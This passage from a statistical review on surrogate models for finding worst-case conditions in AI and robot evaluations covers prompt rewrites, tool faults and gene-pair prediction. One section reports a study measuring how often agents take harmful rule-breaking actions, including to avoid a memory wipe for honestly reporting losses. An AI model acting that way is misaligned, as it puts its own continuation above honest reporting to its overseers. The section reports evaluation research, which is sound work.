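| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 0.9 points smaller |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 0.1 points smaller |
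| AlpacaFarm | Win rate against a reference answer | 1.8 points larger |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, scored from 0 to 5 | 0.03 larger |

Most of these departures from additivity are small. The MMLU figure comes almost entirely from one model, LLaMA-3-8B, whose combined loss was 11.2 points smaller than the sum of its separate losses. The other three models were within 1.3 points of their sums. Guessing gets about a quarter of MMLU's questions right, so a floor effect may have limited LLaMA-3-8B's losses.

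Liu and colleagues publish the complete GSM8K results, which makes it possible to test an additive surrogate on them. Counting the unchanged text as a level of each factor, there are nine styles and four typing-error rates, or 36 configurations per model. Adding the two separate losses predicts the 96 combined results (24 for each model) with an average error of 1.2 points and a largest error of 4.0. (The published standard deviation of the interaction, 5.7 points, must therefore be a mistake.)

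Choosing the style and the typing-error rate that each have the lowest average accuracy finds the true worst case for three of the four models and misses by 0.2 points for the fourth. For all four models, the worst configuration has the highest typing-error rate.

| Model | Style in the worst case | Accuracy, if losses add | Accuracy, measured | Style chosen by averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Arabic | 65.9% | 64.6% | Arabic |
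| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Spanish | 63.5% | 62.3% | Arabic (62.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Portuguese | 41.7% | 41.3% | Portuguese |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Arabic | 35.7% | 37.2% | Arabic |

Changing one factor at a time would have done slightly worse. Without typing errors, Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.2% in the Arabic style and 60.8% in the Portuguese style, so an evaluator who had only these single-change results would have chosen Arabic. With typing errors added, that configuration scored 44.0%, which is 2.7 points above the actual lowest score. The averages do better because they use four results for each style instead of one.

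This search was easy, though, because more typing errors almost always lowered accuracy. The only real choice was among a few styles that were nearly equally harmful.

A harder problem is that the worst case may not be a fair test, because changing the text of a question can change its meaning. Human raters compared a sample of rewritten prompts with the originals and judged that 60.0% to 73.3% had kept the meaning and the key information, depending on the style. For typing errors alone, the share fell from 88.3% at the lowest error rate to 63.3% at the highest. Some of the lost accuracy must therefore come from questions that no longer had the original answer. A search for the worst case will tend to select configurations that produce such questions, because they lower the score just as a model's failures on intact questions do.

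Automated grading adds another source of error. On MT-Bench a language model scores the answers, and in a sample of 96 its scores differed from human ones by 0.90 points on average. It scored answers to clean prompts 0.37 points higher than the human raters did, and answers to prompts with typing errors 0.32 points lower. If these differences held for the whole benchmark, the grader would shift the measured interaction by about 0.7 points, far more than the 0.03 that the study found. With 24 answers per condition, the shift is uncertain by about a point in either direction, so we can't tell from the MT-Bench results whether the effects of the two changes add up.

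### Pairs of faults in tool calls

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests agents that call tools by introducing faults at four stages: confusing tool names or descriptions, unclear user requests, damaged or misleading tool results, and errors while a tool is running. The benchmark has 40 simulated tools, which always return the same output for the same input. The experiments used 16 of these tools and seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each task needed only one tool call, and without faults the models completed 97.9% of the tasks.

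They then tested five pairs of faults at medium and heavy severity, with 16 tasks for each model, pair and severity, or 1,120 in total. They compared each result with the success rate under the more harmful fault alone and with the average of the two single-fault rates. Together these comparisons give enough information to test additivity, though neither does so alone. At medium severity the two single-fault rates averaged 75.4%, so they sum to 150.8%, and subtracting the clean rate of 97.9% gives an additive prediction of 52.9%.

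| Severity | Measured | Losses add | Shares multiply | Only the harder matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 44.8% | 52.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Heavy | 20.0% | 3.5% | about 22% | 29.2% |

At medium severity, pairs of faults did more damage than any of the three rules predicts. At heavy severity, they did much less damage than the additive rule predicts, because the separate losses nearly use up the success rate. The multiplication rule comes close at heavy severity, though its column is approximate because it multiplies averages. An additive surrogate would therefore underestimate the damage from pairs of medium faults and overestimate the damage from pairs of heavy ones.

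The largest extra losses came from two pairs of faults that both included competing results from a tool, combined in one pair with tools that were easy to confuse and in the other with a user request that contradicted itself. Two other pairs did less harm than one of their faults did alone, by 11.4 points for one pair at heavy severity and 7.7 points for the other at medium, so the worst condition in those cases would be a single fault. Zheng and colleagues doubt these reversals are real, since a low starting score or differences between the task sets could explain them.

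The choice of pairs limits what we can learn from this experiment about the worst case. Zheng and colleagues left out combinations that brought every model's score close to zero, because they can't show which model is better. That is reasonable for a benchmark that ranks models, but someone looking for the worst case would want those combinations. Zheng and colleagues also left out many pairs that make no sense together. For instance, if a tool stops with an error, there may be no result left to corrupt.

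Greater severity also did not always mean more harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 43.1% of tasks with medium running errors but 55.6% with heavy ones, perhaps because an obvious failure is easier to recognise than an ambiguous one. An evaluator who tested only the mildest and harshest levels would have missed the most harmful one. The harshest level can also make a task impossible, as with the rewritten questions. When tool results had lost the most evidence, a human could recover the answer, at least in part, in only 7 of 20 cases.

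### Effects that changed with the baseline

The study by Wang and colleagues measures misconduct rather than mistakes. An agent faces a conflict between the rules and either its sponsor's interests or its own survival. In one scenario, the agent's memory would be wiped if it honestly reported a fund's losses. The agent has six tools, three for following the rules and three for breaking them, and its misalignment rate is the share of runs that end with a decisive harmful action. Across 16 scenarios with 25 runs each, the rates of ten models ranged from 22.4% for GPT-5.1 to 98.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

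They then varied five factors for one model, Qwen3-235B: the stakes, how strongly the environment resisted harmful actions, whether the instructions stated the harmful goal openly, the ethical framework, and who was responsible for the outcome. They ran two series of tests, each changing one factor at a time from a different baseline. In the first series, the environment blocked harmful actions. In the second, it gave strong warnings but allowed them. The table gives the change in the misalignment rate, in percentage points.

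| Change | Baseline with blocking (79.7%) | Baseline with warnings (70.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes instead of high | −11.3 | +17.9 |
| Utilitarian instruction | −22.9 | +28.4 |
| "Virtue" instruction | −9.8 | +22.6 |
| Rule-following instruction | −7.8 | −4.7 |
| Goal only implied | −18.0 | −26.1 |
| Agent responsible | −16.9 | −12.7 |
| User responsible | +8.5 | +6.6 |

Three of the seven effects change direction. Wang and colleagues suggest that the environment's response caused this. They propose that an agent told to maximise overall welfare decides to comply when violations are blocked, but finds reasons to break the rules when they are not. If the environment's response did cause the changes in direction, they are order-changing interactions, which an additive surrogate can't represent.

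The data don't establish this. Three configurations appear in both series, because each series also varied the environment's response. With blocking, the misalignment rate was 79.7% in the first series and 64.1% in the second. With strong warnings it was 90.8% and 70.3%, and with mild warnings 93.5% and 98.7%. The same nominal settings gave rates up to 20.5 points apart, so something else must have differed between the series, and that difference could also have reversed the effects.

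A larger design could have distinguished between these explanations. The five factors have 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 216 combinations, and an additive model of them has 11 unknowns. Each series tested 11 configurations, so an additive model fits either series perfectly whether or not the effects add up. Testing whether they do would require runs that change two or more factors at once.

The predicted worst cases also differ between the two series. Both include mild warnings, an openly stated goal and a responsible user, but the first adds high stakes and no ethical instruction, while the second adds low stakes and the utilitarian instruction. Adding the effects gives impossible misalignment rates of 102% and 152%. The exact combination hardly matters in the second series, because mild warnings alone produced a rate of 98.7% and no combination could be more than 1.3 points worse. Combinations could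 differ more in a more cautious model.

As with prompt templates, an evaluator can't assume that the worst level for most models is also the worst for the model under test. Averaged over the ten models, coding scenarios had the lowest misalignment rate of the four domains, but for GPT-5.1 they had the highest, at 45.0% compared with 12.9% to 15.2% in the other three.

### Interactions among the parts of a prompt

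Much larger experiments have measured interactions within a single prompt by removing some of its words, sentences or image patches and recording how the model's output changes. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". A sentiment model rates this sentence positive, but removing "never" makes the rating negative. The effect of "fails" therefore depends on whether "never" is present. Methods that give each word its own score miss this interaction and count both words as positive.

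Each part of the prompt is a factor with two levels, kept or removed, so a prompt with n parts has 2ⁿ versions. If S is the set of parts that differ from a reference version, the output is

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T),

where the sum runs over all groups of parts T. Each F(T) is a Fourier coefficient, and |S∩T| counts the parts that S and T share. For two-level factors with equal weights, this is the functional ANOVA in another notation. Every term equals plus or minus F(T) and contributes F(T)² to the variance. The robot arm in the two-by-two example has coefficients of size 20 for lighting, 15 for the camera and 10 for their interaction.

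With 100 parts there are about 10³⁰ coefficients, but few of them matter. Kang and colleagues found that the important interactions usually involve fewer than five parts. Their method, SPEX, removes parts in patterns taken from error-correcting codes, so it can locate the large coefficients without checking every group. It handles prompts with about 1,000 parts. In a question-answering task with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

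Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that when a group of parts interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too, such as the pairs within a group of three. They took the groups with the largest coefficients, removed one part at a time from each, and checked whether the remaining group also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, it did in more than 80% of cases. This evidence is narrow because it comes from 20 samples of two tasks, sentiment analysis and image captioning, both of which used small models that don't generate text.

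ProxySPEX uses this pattern by fitting decision trees, which build up interactions one part at a time, and then reading the coefficients from the trees. It matches SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth as many runs. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the fitted trees' accuracy in the two tasks where Butler and colleagues checked this.

Across four datasets, ProxySPEX, which includes interactions, reproduced the outputs about 15% to 25% more accurately than an additive model, measured by the share of variance explained. With more runs, ProxySPEX kept improving but the additive model stopped, so more data would not have closed the gap.

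In one of their tests, which closely resembles a search for a worst case, the task was to find a fixed number of parts whose removal would change the output the most. Each surrogate predicted the best set to remove, and the researchers then ran the model without those parts. The sets chosen by ProxySPEX, which includes interactions, changed the output over 20% more than those chosen by the additive model. In another test, they switched off some of a language model's attention heads, components that pass information between words, while trying to keep its accuracy high. The heads ProxySPEX kept gave higher accuracy than the additive model's choices, and also higher accuracy than pick-the-winner, which took the best of 5,000 random sets.

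These results don't apply directly to evaluation scenarios. Removing half the words of a review at random produces text that no user would write, and a word's effect depends on its neighbours much more than, for example, the effect of a scenario's stakes depends on the format of a tool's output. Butler and colleagues would also use about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for a prompt with 100 parts, which is practical when each run is one short query. An evaluator limited to 25 runs of a long agent task can't estimate interactions this way, even if only a few of them matter.

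## Detecting interactions and adding them to the surrogate

An evaluator with 25 runs can't measure every interaction, but may still be able to tell from the scores that an additive surrogate fits badly. Whether they can depends on which configurations they ran, since some designs make interactions undetectable. If the fit is bad, the evaluator can change the averaging rule, add interaction terms, or use knowledge about the direction of each factor's effect.

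### Prediction error and repeated runs

The most direct check for interactions is to fit the surrogate to some of the configurations and predict the scores of the rest. If f has no noise and the fitted runs determine every effect, the predictions are exact when f is additive, so any error comes from an interaction or from working on the wrong scale.

Checking for interactions requires more runs than the model has unknowns. An additive model of five five-level factors has 21 unknowns, so the 25-run orthogonal array leaves only four degrees of freedom for testing the fit. An interaction between two of the factors has 16 free parameters. In this array, 12 of them are indistinguishable from main effects of the other three factors, and only four can show up in the residuals. The surrogate may therefore fit well despite a large interaction. Leave-one-out cross-validation doesn't help, because in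 this array each prediction error is 6.25 times the residual at that run from the full fit.

Noisy scores also cause prediction errors, and repeated runs can separate the two causes. Repeats of one configuration differ only through noise, while the gap between their average and the surrogate's prediction contains both noise and misfit. If the evaluator runs m configurations r times each and the surrogate has p unknowns, the standard comparison is

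F = [r Σᵢ (ȳᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))² / (m − p)] / [Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)² / (m(r − 1))],

where yᵢⱼ is the j-th score at configuration i and ȳᵢ is the average there. The ratio is close to 1 on average if the effects add up. If the evaluator runs the 25-run array twice, and the noise is normal and equally large everywhere, an additive function gives a ratio above 2.76 only 5% of the time.

Estimating an interaction takes four times as many trials as estimating a main effect of the same size with the same precision. In the two-by-two robot example, dim light adds 20 points to the failure rate at the usual camera position and 60 at the shifted one. The main effect is the average of these, 40 points, and the interaction is the difference between them, also 40 points. With 20 trials per configuration, the standard error is 8 points for the average and 17 for the difference, so the evaluator would probably notice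 the interaction. With five trials each, the standard error of the difference is 33 points, and the evaluator could easily mistake the interaction for noise.

This particular interaction disappears on a logarithmic scale, so the evaluator should try a transformation before adding terms to the model.

### The probability that the non-additive share is large

Lin and Joseph's surrogate includes a measure of non-additivity, the share η. A single estimate of η can be far off when runs are few, so Kim and colleagues calculate the probability that η exceeds a threshold T, given the scores. They fix the other parameters at their estimated values, which saves computation but overstates the certainty of the result. With T set to 0.4, their method stops using plain marginal means if this probability exceeds 70%.

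They tested this rule on their nine-input function with adjustable interactions, using 90 runs and 20 repetitions. The first part of the function is additive. The second takes the inputs in three groups of three, and squares a difference between the inputs in each group:

λ[(x₁ − m₁) − (x₂ − m₂) − (x₃ − m₃)]²,

where each m is the middle of that input's range. Multiplying out the square gives products of pairs of inputs, so a larger λ means stronger interactions. The variance shares in the table follow approximately from the published formula.

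| Interactions | λ | Share of variance from interactions | Repetitions in which the rule detected non-additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 1% | 0% |
| Moderate | 0.3 | 30% | 95% |
| Strong | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |

The rule separated these three cases almost perfectly, but the test doesn't show how well the rule works between 1% and 30%. Kim and colleagues chose the thresholds of 0.4 and 70% because these values seemed to work well in their own experiments.

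The rule measures how much the inputs interact, not whether the interactions move the worst case. It would probably flag the robot arm with c = −50, where interactions account for 89% of the variance but the averages still find the worst case. It would probably miss the single odd configuration among 1,024, which moves the worst case but adds only about 4% to the variance.

### Aliasing in a four-run design

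No analysis of the scores can detect an interaction if the design makes it look exactly like a main effect, a problem statisticians call aliasing. The robot arm's four-run design (000, 011, 101 and 110) is an example. In the table, −1 stands for level 0 and +1 for level 1, and the last column is the product of the light and camera columns.

| Run | Light | Camera | Instruction | Light × camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
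| 000 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 011 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 101 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 110 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The instruction column is the last column with every sign reversed. Any change in the score that follows one column therefore also follows the other, so the averages can only estimate the two effects combined. The same is true of light and the camera–instruction interaction, and of the camera and the light–instruction interaction.

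In the version of the robot with c = −30, rewording the instruction adds 5 points to the failure rate. The four runs give an estimate of 20 because the interaction between light and camera contributes another 15. The other four configurations reverse the sign of the alias and give 5 − 15 = −10. The average of the two estimates is the true effect, 5, and half their difference is the contribution of the interaction, 15. One half alone can't separate them, because the additive surrogate has four unknowns and fits each set of four scores perfectly, leaving no prediction errors to examine. Repeating the same runs would only measure the combined effects more precisely.

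One extra run can show that the surrogate is missing an interaction, but not which one. After the first four runs, the surrogate predicts a failure rate of 50% at 111, but the true rate is 35%. On the ±1 scale, this 15-point error equals twice the sum of all three pairwise interactions and the three-way interaction, so any of them could be responsible. Two interactions with opposite signs could also cancel and leave no error.

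### Averaging only the runs nearest the optimum

A level's average score includes configurations far from the worst case, and interactions in those configurations often distort it. Mak and Wu therefore average only some of the scores at each level. Because they are minimising, they use the lowest fraction α and call the result a marginal tail mean. An evaluator looking for the worst case would average the highest scores instead.

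With α = 100%, the method is the ordinary analysis of marginal means. As α approaches zero, it keeps only the best run at each level and becomes pick-the-winner, because each level in the best overall run then has the best score for its factor.

The eight configurations of the robot with c = −30 show how the choice of α can matter. Each level has four results.

| Factor | Average of all four, level 0 | Level 1 | Average of the highest two, level 0 | Level 1 |
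|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 27.5 | 32.5 | 42.5 | 35 |
| Camera | 22.5 | 37.5 | 32.5 | 42.5 |
| Instruction | 27.5 | 32.5 | 35 | 40 |

The full averages select 111, which fails 35% of the time. The averages of the highest two select 011, the true worst case, which fails 45% of the time. Dim light raises the full average mainly by making the mildest configurations worse, and the averages of the highest two leave those configurations out.

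Pick-the-winner would also find 011 here, since the evaluator has run every combination. In the five-by-five grid of Mak and Wu, where lower scores are better, marginal means selected a combination that scored 6, and the best tested run scored 4. A mixture of the two methods, which chose the first factor's level by the single best run and the second's by the full average, selected an untested combination that scored 2.

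A smaller α requires weaker assumptions about f, because the effects have to add up only near the optimum, but it also uses fewer runs, which makes the results less reliable. The lowest of a few observed scores is usually well above the true minimum, a bias that an average doesn't have. Mak and Wu got the best results with α = 100% on the Friedman function, which marginal means minimise well. On DetPep10, where marginal means fail, an α of about 30% worked better than either extreme.

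The evaluator doesn't know the best α in advance. Mak and Wu estimate it from the same runs, separately for each factor:

1. Fit a model with main effects and pairwise interactions to the scores.
2. Draw a new orthogonal array and use the fitted model to generate scores for it.
3. Apply tail means with many values of α to these artificial scores.
4. Keep the values whose chosen configuration has the best score under the fitted model.

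Mak and Wu use the fitted model only to judge how strong the interactions are relative to the main effects, which is easier to estimate than the optimum. They avoid searching the model directly for its optimum because it can be inaccurate where the optimum lies.

They tested the method in three rounds, dropping levels between rounds as they did in their engineering problems. The table gives the median result over 100 trials, and lower is better.

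| Function | Factors | Total runs | Marginal means | Tail means | Pick-the-winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 9 | 71 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| | 18 | 138 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.14 |
| Camel | 8 | 71 | −0.44 | −1.19 | −1.19 |
| | 24 | 210 | −2.08 | −2.08 | 0.26 |
| Shubert | 10 | 87 | −0.0000013 | −0.00030 | −0.00061 |
| | 24 | 210 | −6.3 × 10⁻¹² | −4.1 × 10⁻⁸ | −1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Tail means never beat both of the simpler methods in this table, but they matched or nearly matched the better one on the first four problems. On the Shubert function they reached only a half and a third of pick-the-winner's depth, but still did far better than marginal means. Since neither simple method works everywhere, an evaluator who doesn't know how strongly the factors interact may reasonably choose tail means, accepting a small loss to avoid a large one. On the simulated piston, where marginal means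 had done worst of four methods, tail means did best. On the electrical circuit, where marginal means had done best, tail means came close to them.

The timing of extra runs also mattered. On the 18-factor exponential function, adding 20 runs in the last round lowered the average result from 0.038 to 0.028, while adding 64 in the first round changed nothing. The early runs had already identified the main effects, and the later ones helped with the small remaining interaction.

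Kim and colleagues use the name "marginal tail means" for a somewhat different calculation, which BOMM+ applies when its diagnostic finds strong interactions. They don't discard any runs. Their Gaussian process gives each marginal mean a predicted value μ and a standard deviation s, and they average only the lowest share α of that distribution. For a normal distribution this gives

μ − s · φ(z_α) / α,

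where φ is the normal density and z_α is the point below which a share α of the distribution lies. With α = 50% the rule subtracts 0.80 standard deviations, and with α = 10% it subtracts 1.75. It therefore favours settings about which the model is uncertain, much like the confidence bounds of Bayesian optimisation.

Kim and colleagues argue that this version uses additivity near the optimum, but the formula doesn't clearly support that explanation. Once the parameters of a Gaussian process are fixed, its uncertainty depends on where the runs are, not their scores, so the adjustment can't single out runs with good results. However, they choose α so that the full model, including interactions, predicts the lowest value for the resulting configuration. This limited search of the full model may explain why BOMM+ did well on the functions with moderate and strong interactions.

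### Pairwise terms and the heredity rule

Adding interactions to the surrogate is a more direct fix. With five factors at five levels each, including every pairwise interaction would raise the number of unknowns from 21 to 181, so an evaluator with few runs has to choose which pairs to include.

The usual guide is the heredity principle, that interactions occur mainly among factors that have main effects. The strong form allows a pair only if both factors have a main effect, and the weak form requires at least one. If three of ten yes/no factors have main effects, the strong form leaves 3 of the 45 pairs to consider, and the weak form leaves 24. Mak and Wu use the weak form in the model that tunes their tail means. Butler and colleagues found a related pattern in prompts, where strongly interacting groups usually contained smaller groups that also interacted.

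Both forms of the rule discard exclusive-or patterns, such as the agent's failure when its instructions and document are in different languages, because these patterns have no main effects. An evaluator who suspects such a mismatch can replace the document's language with a factor for whether the two languages are the same. The mismatch then becomes a main effect that an ordinary additive surrogate can find, though this works only for mismatches that someone has thought of.

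*Meta-ANOVA*, Choi and colleagues' method, screens interactions without relying on main effects. It starts from a flexible model fitted to the data, such as a neural network, and measures how much the effect of one input varies with the others. If the effect never varies, the input can't belong to any interaction, so the method drops every group that contains it. It then repeats the test for pairs and larger groups, considering a group only if every subgroup with one fewer input has passed. An exclusive-or pattern passes this screening because changing one language reverses the effect of the other.

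On ten artificial functions, Choi and colleagues measured the chance that their method would rank a real pairwise interaction above a false one. It averaged 92%, compared with 76% and 87% for two methods based on decision trees and 95% and 96% for two designed for neural networks. However, the screening can only be as good as the flexible model it starts from. If that model's training data never included two changes together, its estimate of their interaction is an extrapolation, and the screening will rely on that extrapolation.

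### Kernels that learn which inputs interact

Darges and Weidensager let the data decide how much weight a Gaussian-process-style surrogate gives to each group of inputs. Instead of a separate weight for every group, their kernel has one number Σₖ between 0 and 1 for each input:

k(x, x′) = (1 − Σ₁ + Σ₁k₁(x₁, x₁′)) × … × (1 − Σ_d + Σ_d k_d(x_d, x_d′)).

Multiplying this out gives one term for every group of inputs. A group's weight is the product of Σₖ for the inputs in it and 1 − Σₖ for those outside it. If lighting has Σ = 0.8, the camera 0.6 and table height 0.1, the lighting–camera term has weight 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.43, and the lighting–height term has weight 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.03.

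The method chooses the numbers whose kernel allows a function to pass through all the scores with the smallest norm. The norm measures a function's complexity and penalises variation in terms with low weights. Darges and Weidensager prove that if f were fully known, this problem would have at most one solution, and that the version based on a finite number of runs approaches it as the number of runs grows. In their numerical experiments, the learned kernel could be substantially more accurate than an ordinary product kernel or one with fixed weights.

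An input can receive a high number without having a main effect, so this method doesn't exclude exclusive-or patterns in advance. But when several inputs matter, it gives substantial weight to all the interactions among them, even if only one pair interacts. With Σ = 0.9 for two inputs, their joint term has a weight of 0.81 and each separate term only 0.09. The joint term can also represent some of the separate effects, so the model can still fit an additive function, but the weights don't favor one in advance. The theory also assumes that the scores have no noise and that the inputs vary independently, so it doesn't apply to agents run only once per configuration.

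### Factors with a known direction

Interactions are not a problem if the direction of every effect is known. Suppose that dimmer light, a larger camera shift and a higher rate of typing errors can never improve a system's performance, whatever the other settings are. Then f meets the marginal-conditional requirement, and no configuration is worse than the corner where every factor is at its bad end. A single run at that corner gives the worst-case score, even if failures require all the conditions at once.

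Knowing the direction of only some factors also helps. Suppose there are five factors with five levels each, and the direction of three is known. The evaluator can fix those three at their bad ends and search only the 25 combinations of the other two, which will include the worst of all 3,125 combinations.

The evaluator still needs a surrogate to predict scores elsewhere, or when the remaining factors have too many combinations to run. The isotonic model of Kim and Mak is an additive surrogate with a link. It builds each curve with a known direction from short ramps that rise from 0 to 1. The ramps' weights can't be negative, so the curve can't turn downwards. Inputs without a known direction get curves of any shape. An extension also allows for effects that aren't additive even after the link.

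Earlier isotonic models allowed arbitrary interactions, which is probably why they did worse than an ordinary Gaussian process on the aircraft wing spar. One type places its building blocks on a grid over all the inputs at once, so ten positions for each of ten inputs would require ten billion blocks. Both earlier models had to use very coarse grids to finish within the 30 minutes that Kim and Mak allowed. The models used correct knowledge about f, but their predictions were worse because fitting them well would have taken too much computation.

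The assumed directions may also be wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that one model did better with heavy tool errors than with medium ones, and in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* a sudden displacement of the robot's joints made a blocking object less harmful. Existing runs can sometimes expose such a mistake. If one configuration is at least as far towards the bad end as another on every factor but has a clearly lower badness score, at least one assumed direction is wrong. In the second half of the robot design with c = −30, configuration 010 fails 40% of the time and 111 only 35%, which is impossible if every change can only do harm. The first half contains no such contradiction, so passing this check is only weak evidence that the assumed directions are right.

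### Richer models on unseen pairs of genes

Even when interactions are large, a model that includes them may not predict better than one that doesn't. Biologists have a similar problem when they change the activity of two genes in a cell at once, because there are too many pairs to test. *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (Gao, 2026) compared eight ways to predict how an untested pair changes the activity of the other genes. The training data included each gene in the pair changed individually, but never both together.

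The additive baseline sums the two measured single-gene effects and needs no training. The table shows six of the eight methods. The errors are averages over thousands of genes, and "wins" is the number of test cases in which a method beat the baseline.

| Method | Error, first dataset | Wins out of 75 | Error, second dataset | Wins out of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive baseline | 0.0142 | – | 0.0190 | – |
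| Ridge regression | 0.0118 | 60 | 0.0187 | 18 |
| CPA (neural network) | 0.0175 | 11 | 0.0192 | 29 |
| Transformer | 0.0215 | 8 | 0.0201 | 20 |
| scGPT (pretrained on cell data) | 0.0224 | 6 | 0.0209 | 13 |
| GEARS (uses known gene relations) | 0.0336 | 0 | 0.0512 | 0 |

The average size of an interaction was 68% of the total effect in the first dataset and 104% in the second, and every pair had an interaction of at least 10%. The share can exceed 100% because an interaction can cancel part of the single-gene effects. The neural networks could represent interactions, but the ones they learned from the training pairs mostly didn't generalize to new pairs. Training GEARS on pairs as well as single genes increased its error from 0.0291 to 0.0336.

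Ridge regression, the only method with a lower average error than the baseline on both datasets, is itself additive, since it assigns one effect to each gene and sums them. It estimates these effects from pairs as well as single genes and shrinks them towards zero, while the baseline uses only the single-gene results. An evaluator may therefore gain more by estimating additive effects from a balanced set of combinations than by adding interactions to a model based on single changes.

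The results may be less discouraging for evaluations with a few factors, because each interaction between two five-level factors appears in many configurations, whereas each gene pair is a separate case. The study also measured average error, not whether a method could identify the most extreme pair. On the 20 most affected genes, the baseline had the lowest error in the first dataset (0.212 against 0.231 for ridge regression) but not in the second (0.283 against 0.250).

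Gao also used the additive baseline to identify unreliable predictions, by measuring the average difference between a model's prediction and the baseline's. For every model tested, larger differences tended to go with larger errors, and discarding the half of GEARS's predictions with the largest differences reduced its error by 38%. Some of this relationship follows from the arithmetic, because a model's error can differ from its distance to the baseline by at most the baseline's own error. The method also worked much less well for the 20 most affected genes, where the chance that a bad GEARS prediction was further from the baseline than a good one fell from 99% to 62%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

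Average error understates the risk from unreliable interactions in a worst-case search. The search selects the configuration with the highest prediction, so it favours configurations where the richer surrogate has added the largest harmful interaction, whether or not that interaction is real.

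## How bad the predicted worst case is, and how to check it

The highest of the thousands of predictions in a search is likely to be too high. Its configuration may still be the true worst case, because finding that only requires the surrogate to identify the worst level of each factor. Estimating the score also requires the sizes of the effects, and choosing the highest prediction exaggerates them.

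### The optimiser's curse

Suppose three configurations each fail 40% of the time, and the evaluator's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the three averages 48.5%, because the evaluator picks the one with the largest upward error. With 30 such configurations, the highest estimate averages about 60%. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The effect shrinks as the true values move further apart, as it also does in Smith and Winkler's corrected simulation results from 2007.

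In an additive surrogate, this bias arises once for every factor. Suppose five five-level factors have no effect, so all 3,125 configurations fail 40% of the time. The evaluator runs a 25-run orthogonal array with 20 trials per configuration, so each measured failure rate has a standard error of 11 points. The highest of the 25 averages about 62%. Each level average uses 100 trials and has a standard error of only 5 points, but the highest of a factor's five level averages is nearly 6 points too high on average. The surrogate adds these errors across the five factors, so its predicted worst case averages about 68%, which is further from the true 40% than the highest tested rate. If one level of each factor is clearly the worst, the surrogate picks the same levels regardless of noise, and the bias largely disappears.

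In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured how much luck inflates the top score on public leaderboards, where the selection is among models instead of test conditions. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. After rescaling for the number of tasks, they estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 0.9 points, which is larger than seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score in 2025.

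They also ranked the models on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before their correction and by 0.73 after it. An evaluator can split the tasks the same way, choosing the worst configuration on one half and measuring it on the other. Using the same tasks for every configuration also helps, because luck the configurations share doesn't affect which one scores highest.

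Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this selection. *Inference conditional on selection*, a 2026 review, explains that an interval designed for one fixed candidate no longer has its stated coverage when applied to the highest-scoring one. If 25 configurations have the same true score, a 95% interval around the highest observed score contains the true score only 53% of the time. In the example with five factors that have no effect, an interval around the additive surrogate's highest prediction would contain the true failure rate less than 10% of the time.

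### What a Gaussian process interval covers

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. Suppose true failure rates average 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation. The best guess is then halfway between the estimate and the average, so an estimate of 60% becomes 50%. A Gaussian process makes this kind of adjustment automatically.

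*Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* (2024) explains that, if the model is right, its 95% interval contains the true score with 95% probability given the runs already made. This still holds for the predicted worst case, because the evaluator uses only those runs to choose it. But the interval is for the score of that configuration, which may be lower than the maximum of f. To estimate the maximum, the evaluator can draw many complete functions from the fitted model and record the highest score of each.

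The guarantee fails if the model is additive but f isn't. An additive model gives interactions zero probability, so its interval doesn't account for them. In one example, the model predicted a 35% failure rate with zero variance for a robot configuration that fails 75% of the time. Adding a noise term widens the interval, but it treats interactions as random error when they might be concentrated in the worst case.

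Other wrong assumptions also make the intervals too narrow. *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (Rivera, 2026) found that models that assume the wrong smoothness underestimate their own prediction error. The predictions are relatively robust to this mistake, so a surrogate may locate a bad configuration well and still give a misleading interval for its score.

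Papadopoulos (2023), in *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression*, warns that nominal 95% intervals may cover far fewer than 95% of cases, and corrects them with conformal prediction. The simplest form holds back some runs, measures the surrogate's errors on them, and makes the intervals wide enough to cover the required share of those errors. A 95% interval requires at least 19 held-back runs. The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is completely wrong, but only for a new configuration drawn in the same way as the held-back ones. It therefore doesn't apply to the predicted worst case, which the search chose for its extreme prediction.

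In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example of this problem from aircraft design. They trained classifiers to predict which wing designs would cause an aerodynamic simulation to fail. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking, the classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.71 on held-back designs from the original dataset. On designs proposed by optimisers, they scored 0.41 to 0.75, sometimes worse than guessing.

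### The confirmation run

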